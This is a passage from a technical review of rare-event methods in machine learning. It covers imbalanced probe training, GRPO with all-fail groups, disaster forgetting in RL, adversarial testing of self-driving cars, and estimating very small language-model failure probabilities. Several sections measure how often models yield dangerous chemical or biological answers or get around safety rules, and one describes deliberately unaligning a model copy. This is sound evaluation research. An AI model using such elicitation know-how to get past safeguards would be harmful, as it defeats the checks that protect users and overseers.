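| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

Keeping the normal examples therefore improved the ranking mainly when bad examples were very scarce. The study compares keeping normal examples with discarding them, and keeping them presumably helps the probe learn which differences between inputs are ordinary variation. The linear probes used class weights, so the result isn't evidence against weighting.

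The benefit didn't carry over well to a different kind of spam. When the email probes were tested on text messages, keeping all the normal emails raised AUC by only 0.012 with one to ten bad examples, and recall fell by 0.031. Spam is also a much easier concept than deliberate deception. Even a good probe raises mostly false alarms when the event is very rare. If one answer in a million is dishonest and the probe catches half of them while flagging 1% of honest answers, it raises about 20,000 false alarms for each dishonest answer it catches.

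Other researchers also keep the normal examples when bad or unusual ones are scarce. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a task has the right difficulty for a model. For mathematics, where suitable tasks were plentiful, the researchers discarded examples to balance the classes. For software engineering, they had only 362 suitable tasks out of 1,757, so they kept every example and weighted the loss.

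Keeping plenty of normal examples is less useful without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train probes on unlabelled data to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded an AUC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 by learning from a separate set of easy examples instead. On mathematics problems, however, some probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set.

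### Wrong labels, unknown groups and lower averages

A high loss may mean that the label is wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong and the network is otherwise accurate, the mislabelled examples can make up the entire worst 1%, and minimising CVaR at α = 0.01 then mostly trains the network to fit wrong labels. Focal loss has the same weakness. Lin and colleagues describe it as doing the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers.

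Averaging over groups dilutes scattered errors, but it can fail when a small group borders on a large one. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 common examples and 1,000 rare ones, and 1% of the common ones are mislabelled as rare. Half of the examples labelled as rare are then wrong, and a class weight of 100 multiplies the influence of those errors too. Rare classes are small enough for people to check, and reviewing these 2,000 examples, rather than all 101,000, is probably the best first step before giving them more weight.

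Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, although not for inputs after deployment. Sagawa and colleagues' additional experiments suggest that imperfect groups can still help. CVaR needs no groups, but it is more vulnerable to mislabelled examples and may prepare the network for distributions that will never occur. Neither method can protect a group that is absent from the data. To protect such a group, engineers have to search for failures and train on what they find.

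The last objection is that average performance falls. With group DRO, it fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points in the table above. In Levy and colleagues' ImageNet test, accuracy rose by about four points on the ten worst classes and fell by about one point on average. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common the rare group will be when the network is used. In the hair-colour task, if blond men are the worst group for both networks and the other groups keep their proportions, group DRO gives higher overall accuracy once blond men make up more than about 5.5% of the photographs, up from 0.9% in training. Below that share, group DRO is still the better choice if errors on the rare group are sufficiently worse than other errors.

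## What happens when the model generates its own rare events?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training examples. It tries something, such as an answer to a mathematics problem or a manoeuvre in traffic, and receives a score called the reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces attempt y, and r(y) for its reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward J = Σ π(y)r(y). Since ∇π = π∇ln π,

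∇J = Σ π(y)r(y)∇ln π(y) = E[r(y)∇ln π(y)].

This is the policy gradient, and engineers estimate it by averaging r(y)∇ln π(y) over a sample of the model's own attempts. The frequency of an event therefore changes as the model learns. A rare success becomes more common once training rewards it, and a disaster the model learns to avoid disappears from its training data.

### When every attempt fails

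If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, G independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, which is about 85% for p = 0.01 and G = 16.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of each attempt gets the weight

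A = (r − μ)/σ.

When every attempt fails, r − μ is zero for all of them and the problem contributes no gradient. If exactly one attempt succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then μ = 1/G and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) = √(G − 1)/G. The weight of the success is

A = (1 − 1/G)/σ = √(G − 1).

When one of G = 16 sampled answers is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong answer −0.26. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. A group with one success in 16 therefore gets about half the weight of an evenly split group. Without the division by σ, which some variants omit, it would get less than a quarter.

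Learning from rare successes starts slowly and then speeds up. If a single parameter θ controls p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), following the exact gradient without the division by σ raises p at a rate of about p² while p is small. Doubling p then takes time proportional to 1/p, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes about as long as all the later ones together. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model trained on one hard problem. The model often got no reward until it succeeded once by chance, and then it learned quickly.

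Groups without a gradient are common. Bay and Yearick used an 8-billion-parameter model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups would be all right or all wrong with 8 attempts, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. They also treated the 4% of problems that the model failed in all 64 recorded attempts as useless at any group size. That goes too far, because a problem with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of 64 failures in a row.

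*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. This is weak evidence that these all-fail problems cause poor performance, because a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

### Making rare successes useful

One remedy is to discard groups that are all right or all wrong and keep sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) added this filter as the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. The filter can add a lot of computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch. It may also stop helping. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the filter held back further improvement once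 accuracy had peaked.

Discarding groups also does little for rare successes. At p = 0.01, the filter discards the 85% of groups that would have had no gradient, and the model produces no more successes per attempt than before. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection and gives hard problems more attempts instead. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, or 300 for p = 0.01 and 30,000 for p = 0.0001, so this approach suits only moderately rare successes.

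Starting from partial solutions can help a model learn to find solutions it would otherwise almost never reach. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.1. It will find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts on average. But if it starts with nine correct steps, it succeeds about once in ten attempts. After it has learned the last step, it can start with eight correct steps, and so on. Each of the ten stages needs about ten attempts to succeed, so the total is about 100.

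Qu and colleagues tested a simpler version on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For each problem, they used the beginning of a human solution as a hint, choosing the shortest one that led to a success when they could find one. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. The table shows accuracy on the same problems without hints.

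| Training problems | First attempt | At least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary training made progress because the success rate, though only 0.6%, was above zero. Hints made the most difference when the mixture contained many easy problems, which otherwise dominated training. The gains were smaller on new problems. With easy problems in the mixture, hints raised first-attempt accuracy from 37.0% to 40.5% on one competition and from 61.9% to 62.0% on another.

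The model learned to solve problems without hints partly because it tended to repeat the steps in the hints it was given. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat them, it did better with hints but worse without them. Fine-tuning on the full human solutions instead gave a first-attempt accuracy of 2.0%.

Hints can come from the model itself as well as from people. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took them from the model's earlier correct attempts. Finding the first success still takes about 1/p attempts, but this search only has to be done once. With the search included, training needed half the compute of the best alternative tested to reach the same reward, and its final reward was about three times as high. A model that never succeeds needs help from another source. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) used stronger models' solutions to work out which reasoning a model lacked,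 and with that help the model's accuracy on 98 problems rose from 0% to 46.9%.

A model can also learn from groups in which every attempt failed. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) weights every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the group's other results. The gradient from all-fail groups averages to −∇(1 − p)ᴳ, so it raises the chance of at least one success. But the effect is weak when successes are rare, because failures show only what to avoid. For example, if the model gives one wrong answer half the time, removing that answer only raises p from 1% to 2%, assuming the other answers keep their proportions.

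### New solutions or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new solutions or makes existing ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) claims that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt but could no longer solve some problems that the base models could.

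Bangera and Gupta (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. In their experiment, first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The 94.5% starting figure supports their conclusion for most problems, but the increase to 96.9% doesn't show that the model could already solve the rest.

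In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable after training, while others stopped being solvable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, but first-attempt accuracy kept rising.

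Much of the dispute is about what counts as new. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training that raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two is strictly amplification, but the base model could hardly be said to solve the problem. Training on other problems can also make a solution more likely before the model has ever sampled it, by teaching some of its steps.

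So reinforcement learning probably works mostly by amplification, but it can amplify solutions that were far too rare for these tests to detect. It can also eliminate rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a simple model in which training converges on a wrong approach before sampling a rare correct one.

### Forgetting a disaster

Rare failures have the same arithmetic as rare successes. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, 99.8% of groups of 16 contain no failure and give no gradient. GRPO also gives a lone failure the same weight however bad it is. Suppose one attempt in a group of G has a reward of −L and the others have 0. Then μ = −L/G and σ = L√(G − 1)/G, so the weight of the failure is −√(G − 1), which doesn't depend on L.

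Agents can also forget disasters they have learned to avoid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied agents that use a neural network to predict the future reward of each action. These agents learn from a memory of past experience, which often holds only the most recent steps, so once an agent avoids a disaster, examples of it drop out of the memory. Further training then changes the network's predictions for the dangerous states with nothing to correct them, and the agent may drift back into the disaster. A larger penalty for the disaster doesn't help once the memory holds no examples of it.

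Keeping every experience only delays the problem. If 100 disasters occurred early on and the memory now holds 10 million steps, about one in 3,000 random batches of 32 steps contains a disaster. An agent that stored a separate value for every state would not forget, because updating one state's value would not change the others.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is off-policy sampling, which means learning from examples in proportions that the agent's current behaviour would not produce. They stored the states that came shortly before each disaster in a separate memory and trained a second network, the fear model, to recognise them. Half of each of its batches came from this memory, however rare disasters had become. The agent's learning target for an action then became

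reward + predicted future reward − λF,

where F is the fear model's estimate of the danger in the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On simple test problems, agents with this penalty learned to avoid disaster indefinitely, while ordinary agents kept returning to it. The results on Atari games also improved, most of all on Freeway.

The penalty changes the objective, but the loss in average reward can be small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best policy enters dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, the average reward falls by at most λε. With λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.01. However, training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states makes the fear model overestimate low probabilities of danger, as class balancing does, so the agent may become too cautious. The agent also has to experience some disasters before the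 fear model can learn to predict them, which is acceptable in a game but not when driving on real roads.

### Rare events in driving

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars have trouble with safety because most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events. The problem gets worse as the cars improve, because safer cars encounter fewer dangerous events to learn from.

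Their theorem divides the data into ordinary events and a rare critical set B. Let Y be one coordinate of the gradient on one example, and suppose that the ordinary examples contribute zero to its mean. Setting their gradients to zero then leaves the mean unchanged. If Y² is also independent of whether an example is in B,

E[Y² when in B, otherwise 0] = P(B) × E[Y²],

so the variance falls by a factor of at least 1/P(B). Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ P(B). In terms of the probability itself, the variance is only inversely proportional to it.

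The assumption about ordinary examples matters a lot. In the earlier clipping example, common examples contributed +0.999 to a mean gradient of −1.001, so dropping them would have doubled the estimate. The critical set must also include more than crashes. Liu and Feng point out in their 2022 preprint of the same article that a car has to learn from near misses too, because they show how to avoid a crash.

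Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied the idea to testing by training the surrounding cars in a simulation to provoke crashes with the car under test. When no manoeuvre can lead to a crash soon, the choice of manoeuvre has little effect on the reward and mostly adds noise to the gradient. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes such moments and joins the remaining ones, so that the reward at the end of a drive is credited only to the critical decisions.

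In a first test, the network controlled the eight nearest cars and received a reward for each crash. With dense learning, which discarded 99.3% of time steps, it learned to cause more crashes. It made no progress when ordinary reinforcement learning applied the same algorithm to all the data.

Measuring a realistic crash rate is harder, because provoked crashes are far more common than natural ones. Feng and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights and trained the surrounding cars to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible. When the cars learned from their own current behaviour, the estimated crash rate was too low. They proved that the best policy for collecting data is nearly the inverse of the one being trained, so it should most often take the actions that the trained policy takes least. In practice they collected the data with a fixed policy, and the estimates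 then agreed with those from natural traffic.

The table shows how many tests each approach needed for the same precision, a margin of error of about 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
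| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The simulated results are more convincing than those from the track. For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and got a matching crash rate. Nobody could repeat the track tests 25 million times, so those speed-ups are calculated. With so few tests, the estimate could also look precise while missing an unusual kind of crash. The experiments varied road layouts and the behaviour of other vehicles, but left out hazards such as bad weather.

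Later research addresses the two hardest parts, recognising critical moments and adapting to different cars. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, train a network in several stages to predict danger, increasing the share of critical events in the data at each stage. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the traffic to the car under test, but only in a simplified world with a limited set of positions and manoeuvres.

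Feng and colleagues only tested cars, and left training them on the dangerous events to later work. Several teams took this up in 2026. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) concentrates its attacks on the few moments when an error could cause a crash. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters traffic scenes to expose weaknesses in the current driving policy, and reports strong safety results after about 4 million simulated kilometres.

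Generated scenes should be dangerous but still solvable, because a model learns as little from a crash that no driver could avoid as from a problem it always fails. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), training on replayed traffic gave a crash rate of 18.7%, training on adversarial scenes gave 16.0%, and training only on solvable adversarial scenes gave 14.8%. The last difference is well within the variation between runs, but training on solvable scenes took 27% fewer steps to reach a set crash rate.

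## How can a very low failure rate be measured?

If a model fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when

pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

If the failure rate is above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is less than 5%. When a test of n trials finds no failures, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

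After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses takes three billion clean tests. One failure among the n tests raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n.

Tests that find no failures are also of little use for comparing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens. The code fails if its running time could leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs each, the original model and a version fine-tuned for security typically had no failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate was 0.15% for both. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

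### Related tests and different users

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Suppose an engineer writes 100 scenarios and tests 100 rewordings of each. If the rewordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests are equivalent to only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If the results are only partly correlated, a common approximation is to divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 920 independent tests, and the bound is about 0.33%.

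Distribution shift can cause a larger error. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 test prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of showing no failures. If the same kind of request makes up 1% of real use, a billion uses will produce ten million failures, 33 times the maximum estimated from the test. A larger test with the same mix of prompts would reveal the failure but still underestimate how often it happens in use.

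### Right once or right every time?

Single-try accuracy can hide failures that repeated use will reveal. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They got at least one of four answers right in every family, but all four right in only 85.8% of families on average.

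If every answer were right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, all four would be right 88.5% of the time. That is close to the measured 85.8%, so the errors seem to be scattered over many families rather than concentrated in a few that the models always get wrong. Asking each question once is a poor way to find scattered errors, because a model that gets a question wrong 3% of the time will usually answer it correctly.

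The exam's error rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But repetition has the same effect on much rarer failures. A model that fails on average once in a million uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once over a million uses.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

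A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so it is little help in measuring a query that fails once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment.

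Write p for a query's elicitation probability and give the query the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions the share of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is high:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ b − aψ.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = (b + ln n)/a. The matching elicitation probability pₙ satisfies

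−ln pₙ = e^(−ψₙ) = e^(−b/a) n^(−1/a),

so −ln pₙ falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −ln pₙ drops by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n grows tenfold. If it keeps dropping by a third with each tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 will fail at least 0.2% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

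The main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. Jones and colleagues made most forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, because this takes a single run of the model however small the probability is. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the highest.

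| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, while the fit to all scores underestimated it in 72%.

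Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

This is good evidence that the method can extrapolate, at least roughly, to two orders of magnitude more queries than were tested. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of queries, but they didn't test that. They also drew the small and large sets from the same distribution. The ten highest scores can't reveal a failure with a separate cause, such as a trigger phrase that appears in one query in a million.

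### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets up a test for checking estimates of very small probabilities. The model receives a random input and outputs the token with the highest score. The task is to estimate how often that token is a particular target token.

They used models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of computer code. The tokens within each input are independent. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The models produce the rarest of these tokens only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference values for those tokens have a relative error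 of nearly 50%.

Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,536 model runs. With that budget, direct sampling has about a one in 15,000 chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁹ even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that favour the target and weights the results to correct for this. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token x at each position i separately:

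qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

Here sᵢ(x) estimates how much putting x at position i raises the target's score, and T controls the strength of the change. The estimate comes from gradients averaged over inputs drawn from q, but q depends on s, so the method starts with s = 0 and alternates for 256 rounds between drawing a batch of 256 inputs and updating s.

ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. If the target scores highly only when the last two tokens match, no set of separate token probabilities captures that. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore uses the target's score M(x) on the whole input:

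q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T).

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the network's internal signals or output scores and calculates how often the target would have the highest score under that distribution. Neither method has to find an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

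Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the last-layer activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs. It splits each input's activations into a part a, along one direction that favours the target output, and the remainder b. It then combines every a with every b, which gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, and counts how many would produce the target. Sorting the values of a makes the count fast.

QLD works best when a and b contribute about equally to the event. It can then detect a probability p with about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p. If the event depends on a alone, recombining the parts gains nothing. The method also assumes that a and b are independent, although it only constructs them to be uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the false assumption was limiting it.

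They corrected the estimates to remove zeros, then scored them with the Itakura–Saito loss introduced earlier. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate 3.9 times too low or 11 times too high. "Constant" is the best single guess for all targets and is used here in place of direct sampling.

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
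| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average at every model size. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. Results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one distribution, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS had the lower loss on Spanish, at 1.66 compared with 2.19.

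The comparison somewhat favours importance sampling, because it also computes gradients and needs separate runs for each target, while QLD can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target. Importance sampling can also fail completely in cases where another approach is easy. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate as about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

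The benchmark is also much simpler than the failures that worry people. An engineer could just block a single dangerous token, and real prompts don't consist of independent random tokens.

### Nine steps of one in ten

Multilevel splitting breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It requires a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. If F₁, F₂, …, F₉ are the events that the score passes higher and higher thresholds, and passing the last one means failure, then

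P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₉ | F₈).

With thresholds that make each factor 0.1, the product is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw N random cases and set the first threshold so that a tenth of them pass.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N cases again.
3. Change the copies at random, in a way that respects the original distribution, and reject any change that takes a case back below the threshold.
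4. Set the next threshold so that a tenth of the new cases pass, and repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level.

If the N cases at each level are independent, each factor has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and the product of all nine factors has a squared relative error of 81/N. With N = 10,000, the nine levels use 90,000 cases in total and give a relative error of 9%. Direct sampling would need about 120 billion cases for the same precision. In practice the copies remain similar to one another, so the error is larger.

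How well splitting works depends on the score. If every non-failure scores zero, the score gives no basis for choosing among them, and splitting is no better than direct sampling. If the score rises along one route to failure but not another, splitting can miss the second route entirely.

Because text is hard to change in small steps, Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the signals in a network's last layer, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Their score is the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token, and this margin is negative until the target ranks first. Random changes must be consistent with the distribution of the signals. This distribution is not known exactly, so they fit one with heavier tails than the normal distribution. In tuning tests, a normal distribution gave a loss about five times as high. The fitted distribution treats the signals as independent, which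 caused some severe underestimates, mainly on hexadecimal strings.

### How to score an estimate

Parulekar and Liu also object to the correction that Wu and Hilton applied before scoring. Fitting it requires the true probabilities, which an engineer estimating a real failure rate doesn't have. The correction also obscures how often importance sampling returned zero for the rarest targets. They propose the loss

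∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂,

multiplied by p^(α−2) so that rare and less rare events count about equally. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is the Itakura–Saito loss, under which an estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. With α = 1.5 and ε = 0, both cost about 3. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

The best-performing method depends on α. With α = 1.5, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate, which that loss penalizes lightly. An auditor who is mainly worried about underestimates might therefore prefer QLD, but it may not overestimate on another model.

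The choice of ε matters too. With α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the value Parulekar and Liu used for that α, an estimate of zero incurs a penalty of about 1,070 if the true probability is 10⁻⁶ but only 30 if it is 10⁻⁹. A few zero estimates for the less rare targets can therefore dominate a method's average penalty.

### Learning a score from examples

For many failures, nobody can write down a score that rises before the failure happens. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a score from labelled examples. It compares a network's internal signals on failures and normal cases, and scores a new case by how close it is to the failures. On images of handwritten digits, this reduced the average error 400- to 500-fold compared with splitting that used a conventional score.

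They also estimated how often simulated users would get around a language model's safety rules. Their estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test can't confirm an accuracy of 2.6%. The method also needs labelled failures to correct for cases that score highly but are harmless.

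Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the splitting estimate is more than 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time, even if the engineer stops early. This limits false alarms but does not protect against underestimates, which are usually more dangerous.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

In Wu and Hilton's task, the input is random and the model's response to each input is fixed. In ordinary use, a model also samples its words, so the same prompt can occasionally produce a dangerous answer. In 2026, several teams developed methods for estimating the probability of such an answer.

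In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt techniques from statistical physics. They first define the event, then estimate its probability, and then study the rare answers themselves. They demonstrate this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, asking how often it writes something very hard to read.

If φ(y) is the reading difficulty of story y, they sample from

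p_λ(y) ∝ e^(−λφ(y)) p(y),

which favours difficult stories when λ is negative. To do this, they cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. They repeat this for several values of λ and combine the samples by umbrella sampling, a technique from molecular simulation that uses the overlaps between sets of samples to work out their relative probabilities.

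Weighted ensembles estimate a failure rate without changing the model's distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, let a model write many answers at once and pause regularly to shift computation towards the ones that seem more likely to fail. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and five of them seem more likely to fail. The method replaces those five with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.001, and replaces the other 95 with 50 copies drawn from among them, each with a weight of 0.019, so each group keeps its total weight. The model then continues all 100 answers as usual, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

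This estimate is unbiased even if the judgement of what looks promising is useless, but a poor judgement makes it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested several options, using 14,336 samples per run, on a story model that produced toxic text with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The row for direct sampling was calculated from the formulas for sampling error.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate | Runs that gave zero |
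|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Twisted SMC, a rival method | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk, a rival method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, internal signals then toxicity score | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

The toxicity score worked badly on its own because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. Grouping early drafts by the model's internal signals worked better, but the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its standard deviation was larger than the probability it was estimating. Its average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but that value came from about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by 28%.

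A more distinctive advantage of weighted ensembles is that their samples can be reused if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the probability of failure from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The versions using internal signals gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. Reusing samples from the two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated their samples on the original event.

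### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Another approach is to sample from a second model that fails often, then correct for the difference between the two models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the original model to make the event more likely. If the copy produces only the easiest form of the failure, the estimate will miss the others, so the training also limits how far the copy departs from the original. The training needs a smooth signal that points towards the event, but no examples of it.

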